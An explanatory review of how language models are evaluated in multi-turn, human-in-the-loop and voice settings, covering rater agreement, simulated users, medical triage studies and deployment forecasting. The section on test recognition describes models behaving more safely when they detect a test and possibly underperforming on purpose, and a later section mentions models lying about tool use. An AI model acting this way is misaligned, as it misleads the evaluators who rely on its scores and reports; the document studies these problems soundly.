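### Why the turn-by-turn analysis failed

Rein and colleagues tried to measure change within conversations by asking three clinicians to rate 492 model replies for safety and for whether they were fit to send. The clinicians agreed so little that the researchers withdrew the analysis.

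They measured agreement with κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching ratings and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, then:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Suppose two clinicians each rate 90 per cent of replies as safe, but choose them at random. They will agree on 82 per cent of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). κ is 0 if their actual agreement is 82 per cent, 0.5 if it is 91 per cent, and 1 if it is perfect.

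Agreement between the clinicians (κ) was about 0.03 on the safety of individual replies and about 0.05 on whether they were fit to send. It was 0.64 when the same clinicians judged the specific criteria for the last reply.

κ can be low even when raters usually agree. When nearly all ratings are the same, chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements can push κ close to zero. For example, the clinicians gave matching verdicts on 92.8 per cent of criteria about disclaimers, but κ was only 0.274.

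Even so, ratings with a κ of 0.05 are of little use for finding drift. If each clinician marks one reply in ten as unfit to send, the probability that a reply marked by one is also marked by another is 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 14.5 per cent. That is barely above the 10 per cent expected if they marked replies independently. With a κ of 0.64, the probability would be about 68 per cent. If clinicians can't agree on which replies are bad, we can't use their ratings to tell whether bad replies become more common after the second message or the twentieth.

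More specific questions might work better. The clinicians agreed most on whether a reply contained identifiable content, such as a disclaimer or a crisis resource. Researchers could ask about such content at every turn, although this would miss subtler changes in tone.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Nolan's *'I think you're testing me'* (October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. According to the news site Forkast, the AI evaluator Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests in 41.1 per cent of its responses when it reasoned at length. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra.

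To see how this could affect predictions, suppose a model responds safely 99 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 90 per cent of the time otherwise, and never mistakes real use for a test.

| Share of tests recognised | Safe responses in tests | Safe responses in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 40% | 93.6% | 90% |
| 80% | 97.2% | 90% |

A developer who saw scores rise from 93.6 to 97.2 per cent between two models might conclude that the newer one was safer, even though users would see no difference. Rankings can also be wrong, because a model that recognises more tests could score higher than one that is safer in ordinary use.

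Recognising a test can inflate a model's scores for manner and safeguards more than its capability scores. A model that can respond well may do so only when it detects a test. Detecting a test doesn't enable it to solve a problem that is beyond it, although it could deliberately do worse. More turns won't necessarily help, because a long simulated conversation gives the model more chances to notice something artificial. Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to the companies' chatbots.

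The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving differently. OpenAI still lists test recognition as one of the limits of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, and warns that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

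## What happens when the test is a live exchange with a person?

People who consult a language model often do much worse than the model alone. In a British study of medical decisions, three models given the full description named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent. Tests with simulated users did not predict this result.

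Most of the multi-turn tests described so far used simulated users or messages written in advance. Neuroscientists moved from recorded speech to live conversation partly because a recording can't respond to the listener. Simulated users do respond, even the scripted one that revealed maths problems piece by piece. But these tests leave out a real person, who might forget to mention a symptom, misread the reply or ignore good advice.

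### Medical decisions with and without a model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a preprint later published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in a medical situation. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

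The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used an internet search or their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Alone, with the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
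|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In conversation, the models named a relevant condition 69 per cent of the time on average, 26 percentage points less than when they were tested alone. People then left many of these conditions out of their final answers, which lowered the success rate by at least another 34 points.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the person left important details out of the first message, and added more later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

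People also had difficulty choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Their shorter lists were also less likely to include a correct condition, which explains part of the second loss.

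The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. If a third of the people with a model succeeded, for example, about 47 per cent of the control group would have. Choices of action did not differ significantly between the groups, and only 43 per cent were correct overall. The models alone chose correctly 56 per cent of the time.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the control group's advantage is good evidence that people did worse with these models than with their usual sources, at least at naming conditions. But the participants were acting out a scenario for £2.25. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, ask more questions or take the advice more seriously.

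### Could a cheaper test have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded.

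The researchers then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each person. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did. They were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never.

A regression line shows how well the simulated patients predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult:

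real users' accuracy = *a* + *b* × simulated users' accuracy

If *b* were 1, real people would do ten points better on a scenario where simulated patients did ten points better. For choices of action, *b* was between 0.20 and 0.33, so the same gap in simulation corresponded to only two or three points for real people. For naming conditions, *b* was between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation had no predictive value. Each estimate comes from only ten scenarios, so the exact values are uncertain.

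These regressions compare scenarios, not models, and three models are too few to test whether scores predict how models rank in conversation. Command R+ was the worst of the three when tested alone and the best in conversation, but the differences in conversation were within the margin of error.

### Later studies of health advice

A German experiment also found that a language model did not improve people's decisions. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 people read a real patient's description of symptoms and judged how urgent they were, before and after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Accuracy barely changed with ChatGPT's advice, from 54.8 to 54.2 per cent, but rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent with Ada's. The researchers had given ChatGPT the complete description, so missing details can't explain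 why it didn't help. Either its advice wasn't good enough or people didn't use it well. Participants could only read the advice, not ask ChatGPT to explain it.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by Google researchers, had a more encouraging result. In it, 13,917 Fitbit users described their symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini. For 517 people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether the chatbot's five suggestions included that diagnosis. The chatbot's odds of success were 2.56 times those of clinicians who read the same conversations.

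Versions of SymptomAI that asked follow-up questions before giving their final diagnosis were also about 28 per cent more accurate on average than one that let the user guide the conversation. This fits Bean and colleagues' finding that people leave out important details, and suggests that a model can recover many of them by asking. But the study scored the model's diagnoses, not what people decided to do, so it did not measure the second loss, between the model's suggestion and the person's final answer.

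Tests of newer health chatbots often still leave out human users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 written cases under varying conditions. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that it designed the product for people to ask follow-up questions and add context, not to give a single response to a medical scenario.

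*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six newer models the same cases in several formats. On four clear emergencies, the share of replies that were not urgent enough ranged from 16.7 to 50 per cent depending on the format. Neither test involved live users, so it remains uncertain whether people now benefit more from stronger models than Bean and colleagues' participants did in 2024.

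### Turning a benchmark into a conversation

Medical scenarios differ from exam questions in many ways besides the presence of a person. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) removed most of these differences by using the same questions throughout. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others with the help of GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The workers earned ten cents for each correct answer.

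MMLU is usually scored by having the model reply with a single letter. Across models and subjects, these scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 points. When the researchers let the model answer freely, as it would in a chat but still without a human user, the average difference fell to 10 points.

GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank when people were involved. It was 25 points when the models answered freely on their own, 9 points when people went straight to the model, and 5 points when they first tried the question themselves. A simple model shows why a lead might shrink. Suppose people adopt the model's answer in a fraction *f* of cases and otherwise give their own:

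joint accuracy = *f* × model's accuracy + (1 − *f*) × person's accuracy

The difference between two models is then *f* × 25 points, or 9 points when *f* is 0.36. However, real people don't adopt answers at random. Chang and colleagues found that users sometimes noticed Llama's mistakes, which helped the weaker model, while incomplete questions limited GPT-4o's performance.

The model's accuracy on a question also only weakly predicted how often people got it right with the model's help. The correlation was about 0.45, whereas two samples of the model's own answers would have correlated at roughly 0.9. For people who went straight to the model, adding their accuracy without help as a second predictor raised the correlation only to 0.63. GPT-4o was still the better choice on average, but its score alone greatly exaggerated its advantage.

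### How simulated users differ from people

Researchers have compared real and simulated users most closely on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of a shop or an airline. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

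The simulated customers were clearer and more cooperative than real ones. GPT-4o sent short messages 1 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people, and was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. A simulator might open with a name, an email address and an order number, where a person would write only that she needs help with a return. When things went badly, people were more likely to complain, while simulators politely tried another approach.

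All this makes the agent's tasks easier. It completed 63.6 per cent of them with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, and telling one simulator to act more like a person made it less realistic overall.

The success rates are questionable, because software marks each task by checking the final state of a database. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the software marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as successes.

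Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated user in five attempts, then recruited people in four countries. To measure the mismatch, they calculated:

*E* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> |*h*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>i</sub>|

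Here *h*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>i</sub> are the success rates with people and simulated users at level *i*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the share of human conversations at that level. For Americans, *E* was 15.1 points. The average success rates were much closer, at 45.2 per cent with people and 50 per cent with simulated users, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with only 39 per cent of people.

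The way the researchers sorted the tasks probably explains part of the first difference. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row, so the hardest group probably includes some tasks the agent can sometimes complete. The fall from 60 to 39 per cent is harder to explain this way.

Simulated users also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The mismatch *E* was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. A company that relied on simulated users could therefore fail to notice that its agent serves some customers worse.

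Both studies had people talk to only one agent, so they show how far simulated scores are from real ones, but not whether simulated users rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking. Data from real conversations may also improve the simulators. When Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on part of ChatBench, its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions rose by more than 0.2.

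### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can also build tests from past conversations between people and models. They give a new model the conversation up to a certain point and score its next reply. The messages keep their spelling mistakes, vague descriptions and sudden changes of subject. The comparison between models is fair because every model answers the same history.

But the logged user can't react to the new reply. Suppose the original model asked a user how long she had been coughing, and she answered "about a week". If the new model asks whether she has a fever, the next message in the log is still "about a week". A replayed conversation is open loop in this respect, like recorded speech.

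*M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, calls this problem context mismatch and compares two ways of handling it. One keeps the new model's replies in the history, so the user's later messages may not fit. The other puts reference replies in the history, so the conversation makes sense but the model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. An automated user that adapts to each reply avoids the mismatch, but each model has a different conversation, which makes the models harder to compare.

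The clinicians in the SymptomAI study also worked from logged conversations. They might have asked different questions if they had interviewed the patients themselves, so the result shows only who drew better conclusions from the chatbot's interviews.

Scoring the original conversation as a whole keeps the person's real reactions, but it can assess only the models that took part. For example, in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters judged the communication skills of the models in Bean and colleagues' study. They read the longest conversations from two of the scenarios, and those conversations may not be typical of the rest.

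### Models that listen while they speak

In a spoken conversation, a model must also decide when to talk. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* explains that earlier voice assistants took turns, with a separate detector deciding when the model could start its reply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* notes that detectors that rely on silence can mistake a short pause for the end of a turn. An assistant that waits for 700 ms of silence will interrupt anyone who pauses longer, and it will still take more than three times as long to reply as people do, since they typically take 200 ms.

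Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time. They can stop when someone interrupts or say "mm-hm" without taking over the conversation. *One model talks, another one thinks* traces them from Moshi, a research model released in 2024, to the voice mode in ChatGPT.

*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains how Full-Duplex-Bench, a series of tests that began in 2025, scores these models. Its first version measures how often a model starts talking after the user finishes, interrupts or pauses. It also tests backchannels, short signals of attention such as "mm-hm". These scores are informative only together, because a model that starts talking at every opportunity would respond to every interruption but fail every pause. According to *D2* (2026), a model called BayLing-Duplex responded to every interruption and correctly stayed silent in 72 per cent of pauses. Speed also matters, and the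 model took about 5.2 seconds to respond to interruptions.

The first version uses recorded or synthetic users, who can't react to what the tested model does. Version 2 replaces them with another voice model, which holds a conversation of several turns. *Instruct-FD* (2026) objects that this makes results harder to reproduce and limits the test to situations that the model playing the user can handle.

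A system can be good at conversational timing without having much knowledge. *TurnBench* (2026) tested 14 systems on recognising when a speaker had finished or someone had interrupted. The best, VAP, detected 84.5 per cent of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 ms. VAP only predicts when people will speak, so it would score zero on a test of knowledge. According to gentic.news, the company Thinking Machines reported in May 2026 that its own small model scored 77.8 on a test of full-duplex conversation, compared with 46 to 54 for voice models from OpenAI and Google.

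These results don't show whether text scores correlate with turn-taking scores, because that would require running both kinds of test on the same models. *D2* comes closer by turning ordinary voice models into full-duplex ones, then testing both their timing and whether they still answer spoken questions as well as the originals. For some products, a single text score wouldn't describe the whole system. GPT-Live-1 can pass difficult questions to another model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026), so one model may supply the answer while another controls the timing.

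A model can stop when interrupted and still give a poor reply. Willison (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.8 Live for facts about the brown pelican, interrupted it and asked for different ones. The model stopped, but its next reply repeated that the bird's pouch holds three gallons. The transcript can include words the software never played aloud, so Willison may not have heard the fact the first time. In text chat, by contrast, the user can read everything the model has written.

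Full-duplex models also have trouble deciding when to interrupt. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) tested whether they would speak up when a user said something false or mentioned a hazard. It found that they spoke up when asked to, but not when the situation called for it. An ordinary text test can't reveal this weakness because the user always finishes before the model responds.

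## Where does the comparison between brains and language models fail?

The comparison is weakest on memory. A researcher can copy a chat with a language model, rewind it and change the model's earlier replies, but can't do any of this with a person's memory of a conversation. Researchers in the two fields also ask different questions and use different kinds of test items. Several lessons about method still apply to both.

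### What carries over

Researchers in both fields learn most when they isolate one factor and then test it in realistic use. Experiments with single syllables suggested when infants learn the sound categories of their language, and experiments with nursery rhymes largely confirmed the timing. Language model researchers split maths problems into short messages to isolate the effect of revealing details gradually, and later experiments tested what happens when users change their minds.

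Live interaction involves factors that are absent from recordings and scripts. People in conversation have to plan a reply while listening, and someone consulting a chatbot may forget to mention a symptom or ignore good advice.

Realistic tests also need controls, because the features of natural speech vary together, and so do those of real chats. A long chat may go badly because of its length, because the task is hard or because the model made an early mistake. There is no single realistic setting to aim for either. Di Liberto and Ip point out that continuous speech varies in accent, emotion, audio quality and number of speakers, among other things, so they advise caution about conclusions from any single study.

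### Mechanisms and scores

Neuroscientists mostly ask whether a mechanism operates in more than one setting, while evaluators ask how well a model will do or how it will behave. A mechanism can generalise even when its effect is halved, but a developer whose model's score falls from 90 to 45 per cent has a serious problem, even if the model works the same way in both settings.

Knowing the mechanism can improve predictions. If a model fails because it relies on its old replies, developers can expect problems when users change their requests. But a mechanism found in one task may not apply to others, even within the same model. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* examined Qwen3-14B's internal activity for signs that editing an earlier reply would improve the final answer. In comparisons that accounted for differences between tasks, helpful edits changed the model's later internal states more than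 edits that made no difference. However, no single sign worked for every task. A shift in the model's attention to earlier replies distinguished helpful edits in tasks involving software commands, but not in those involving Python functions or table captions.

### A point in a chat as a test item

A model's reply depends on the history it receives. If *u*<sub>i</sub> and *a*<sub>i</sub> are the messages from the user and the model at turn *i*, then *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* writes the history and the next reply as:

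*C*<sub>t</sub> = (*u*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …, *u*<sub>t</sub>)

*a*<sub>t</sub> ~ *p*(· | *C*<sub>t</sub>)

A language model's software draws each reply at random from probabilities that depend on the conversation history. If the model works only from this text, a history loaded from a saved file has the same effect as one from a live chat. Any point in a chat can therefore become a single test item, consisting of the history and the next reply. Neuroscientists can play the same recording to a person twice, but the second time the person has already heard it.

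The gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores is then largely a matter of which histories the test includes. If *s*(*h*) is the model's average score after history *h*, and *p*(*h*) is how often that history occurs in use, then:

score in use = Σ<sub>h</sub> *p*(*h*) *s*(*h*)

Here is an invented example.

| History | Share of test items | Share in real use | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
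| One message | 100% | 50% | 90 |
| Several messages, no mistakes | 0% | 35% | 80 |
| Several messages, an earlier mistake | 0% | 15% | 40 |

The test score is 90, but the score in use is 45 + 28 + 6 = 79. The model is the same in both cases, and adding the missing histories to the test in the right proportions would remove the gap. But those proportions depend partly on the model, because its mistakes become part of later histories and can lead to more mistakes.

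### Replacing a model's earlier replies

Researchers can test whether a model's earlier replies cause its later failures by editing the conversation history. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* started with finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. It replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100.

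That small average combines large changes in both directions. The table shows the results for the tasks with right or wrong answers.

| Original final answer | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right (1,329) | 1,134 | 195 |
| Wrong (595) | 303 | 292 |

Removing a model's earlier replies from the conversation fixed about half the failures but turned about 15 per cent of the successes into failures. It raised scores on software commands by 22 points but lowered them on Python functions by 13, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier replies.

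Some answers would have changed without the edit, because a second attempt can turn out differently. To check for this, the researchers took 40 conversations from Qwen3-14B that had gone badly and regenerated the final reply with and without the edit. Scores were about 36 points higher with the edit, so a second attempt alone can't explain the gain. This figure applies only to failed conversations from one model and would be much too high for conversations in general.

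Shortening the history doesn't explain the effect either. In 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 when a single "Acknowledged" replaced each reply.

In a second experiment, called Turn Surgery, the researchers replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite all its later replies to the same user messages. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than in a single turn, and at least one replacement improved the result in 63.7 per cent of them. For tasks with right or wrong answers, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48.4 per cent of conversations.

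These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because each conversation had about six replies to replace and so about six chances to improve. If every new attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success regardless of the edit, 47 per cent of failed conversations (1 − 0.9⁶) would have at least one success. The comparison with unedited replays is better evidence. Across 219 replacements in the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, the edit raised scores by an average of 8.5 points. It helped in 57 cases, did harm in 35 and made no difference in 127.

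The effect of replacing a reply had almost no correlation with how far it was from the end of the conversation. *Agentic Context Management* removed 111 passages from models' replies, one at a time, and also found that their influence was uneven. The average effect was close to zero, but 16 of the removals changed accuracy by at least 25 points, compared with about nine expected by chance.

Researchers can also plant a mistake in the model's conversation history. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) gives the model a complete problem, adds a made-up reply in which the model answers with a wrong number, and then asks for the final answer. The user's messages contain everything the model needs to solve the problem, so the design isolates the influence of the wrong answer.

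### Real chats with shorter histories

The conversations in those experiments all came from split-up test questions. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* used 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges. Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply after seeing either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 compared the replies. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with the reduced history.

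| What the model saw besides the current message | Similar quality | Similarly on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 | 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 | 4 |
| Only the user's earlier messages | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Other models wrote the earlier replies in this comparison, which came from the original chats. When the history instead contained the tested model's own replies, leaving them out improved the results for two of the four models. A model's own replies can therefore worsen its results more than another model's replies do, although the study doesn't show why.

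Another language model flagged 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3 per cent) as inappropriately carrying over something from an earlier reply. In one example, a user had code for one method of plotting data and asked for another, but the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

To rule out length as the cause, the researchers took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the new replies had the problem. This result is less decisive than it looks, because a model can't carry over a false fact that is no longer in the history. They also reran only the replies that had the problem, and some of those might have improved on a second attempt even with the history unchanged. Rerunning them that way, as in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, would have shown how many.

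One of GPT-5.2's replies apologised for the unrelated text as if the model had written it, whereas a person would know that she had never said it.

### Predicting failures from real histories

If the choice of histories matters so much, histories from real use should give better predictions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply and counted failures of 20 kinds, such as lying about tool use. After the model's release, they compared these counts with its failures in real use.

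When the rate of a failure rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time. The team also compared it with some of OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused failures before and cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For that content, the usual tests were right 54 per cent of the time and the simulation 92 per cent. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

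That correlation is high partly because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better on the rates that changed substantially, predicting eight of 11 more accurately.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own users as well as older ones from GPT-5.2's users. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, rather than from the older histories. If the software had matched perfectly, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The worst in the actual forecast was wrong by a factor of 21 and concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the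 answer. In early trials, simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve the predictions, which supports treating a history and its next reply as a single item.

Public chats from 2023 and 2024 were also useful for predicting failure rates. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent models continue about 100,000 of these chats, and their predictions were within a factor of roughly three on average. The predictions were much worse for six kinds of failure linked to tools and longer tasks, which those chats rarely include.

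### What a saved chat leaves out

The text of a chat is sometimes not enough to recreate the situation, because a service may also give the model stored facts about the user from earlier chats. A test that omits these facts gives the model a different history. This is fairly easy to fix if the researcher has access to the stored facts, because they are usually text too.

Tools are a harder problem because an agent can change files, bookings or customer accounts, and copying the chat doesn't restore them. Letting an unreleased model act on live accounts could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with made-up tool responses, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate tool responses in coding tasks. When they gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code and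 other records, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without these materials, the judge did so 11.6 per cent of the time.

Researchers also have less freedom to edit a history when the model uses tools. In a test of telephone support, three models succeeded in 68 to 79 per cent of cases with the full history. When *Agentic Context Management* removed the models' own messages, which included the results of their checks on the customer's phone, success fell to zero.

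Because models sample their replies randomly, one reply per item isn't enough. Even with the software set to choose the most likely token, only 43 of 60 large Turn Surgery effects kept the same direction over three runs. Developers can also change a product without announcing it. Williams and colleagues found that a typical failure rate varied more during one model's use than between that model and the next. They suggest changes to the model's instructions as one possible reason. A saved chat may therefore give different results a few weeks later, even under the same product name.

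### Syllables and benchmark questions

A benchmark question can be as rich as a real request, with a full description of a program to write or a patient's symptoms, whereas the syllable "ba" is far simpler than ordinary speech. Many real chats are also close to single-turn. About 67 per cent of the chats in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had only one or two user messages. Even in the longer chats studied in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, 36.4 per cent of the user's later messages made sense on their own.

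Single-turn questions therefore represent chatbot use better than syllables represent speech. However, benchmark questions usually include all the information the model needs and have one right answer, while real requests are often vague. The exam-like wording of benchmark questions can also help a model detect that it is being tested.

### Practice on the test

Listeners don't grow up hearing isolated syllables, so a laboratory test may be unfamiliar enough to change how their brains respond. The usual concern with language models is that the test is too familiar. Developers can train models on questions like those in benchmarks, which may make the models better at tests than at conversation. An artificial test may therefore fail to detect a process that listeners use every day, but overestimate what a model can do for its users.

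This difference isn't permanent, because developers can train models on conversations too. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, this training nearly closed the gap between one model's single-turn and multi-turn scores. Evaluators can also use new questions or private chats that the model hasn't seen, although any collection they publish could end up in later training data.

### One model and millions of users

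Neuroscientists test a few dozen people to learn about people in general, so they need to know how much individuals differ. An evaluator may care about only one model, which will answer millions of people. She needs a large sample of conversations, because even a very rare failure will affect someone.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a test of 1 million is:

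1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Evaluators can look for such failures by testing a larger share of risky conversations, then weighting the results to match real use. If risky conversations make up 0.1 per cent of real use but half of the test, each risky conversation gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. This method still won't find failures that occur only with new tools or new kinds of request.

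Individual differences still matter because users vary even when the model is the same. A shopping agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, so an average score can hide which users a model serves badly.

### When embeddings predict brain activity

A language model's embeddings can predict brain activity during a story, but this does not show that brains and models would respond alike to a change of test. Researchers use the recording to fit the weights that map embeddings to brain activity, and they usually score the prediction with a correlation, which ignores the size of the response.

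Suppose a model's embeddings give each word a value *x*, and a brain area responds with 2*x* to words in a list and 6*x* to words in a story. Researchers who fit separate weights for lists and stories would find a perfect correlation in both, even though the brain area's response is three times as large for stories. They couldn't tell from these correlations whether the model's test score would rise, fall or stay the same in a conversation.

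The brain's response can also change while the embeddings stay the same. *Large language models reveal the neural tracking of linguistic context* studied people who heard several talkers at once. Their brain activity reflected earlier context for both the speech they followed and the speech they ignored, but that context spanned fewer words for the ignored speech. The embeddings depend only on the words, so they contain no information about which talker a listener was following.

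A language model may predict brain recordings well without processing language as the brain does. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three widely used sets of recordings. Some earlier studies had put sentences from the same passage in both the fitting data and the test data. With that split, a model that used no information about language, only the assumption that recordings from nearby moments are similar, did at least as well as GPT-2 XL. When whole passages were kept for testing, that model's predictions were worthless, while GPT-2 XL's were weaker than before but still clearly better. Simple features such as word rate and position in the passage were also competitive with trained language models. Many other studies avoid these problems.

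Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used fMRI from people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Embeddings predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, but embeddings that used context did not consistently predict it better than fixed ones. The contextual embeddings used only the current sentence, which may have limited their advantage. Hadidi and colleagues, by contrast, found that fixed embeddings were worse. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set stricter standards, including that a model's features predict better than the same features deliberately shifted in time. None of the 146 comparisons met all the standards, though few had enough independent data to rule out an effect.

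*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* finds a closer match between brains and models, linking a model's successive layers to the timing of brain activity. But it also notes large differences in design, and suggests that networks which process words over time may resemble the brain better. To learn whether brains and models respond alike to a change of test, researchers would need to make the same change for both, such as replacing a word list with a story, and compare how it affects each one's understanding of the words.
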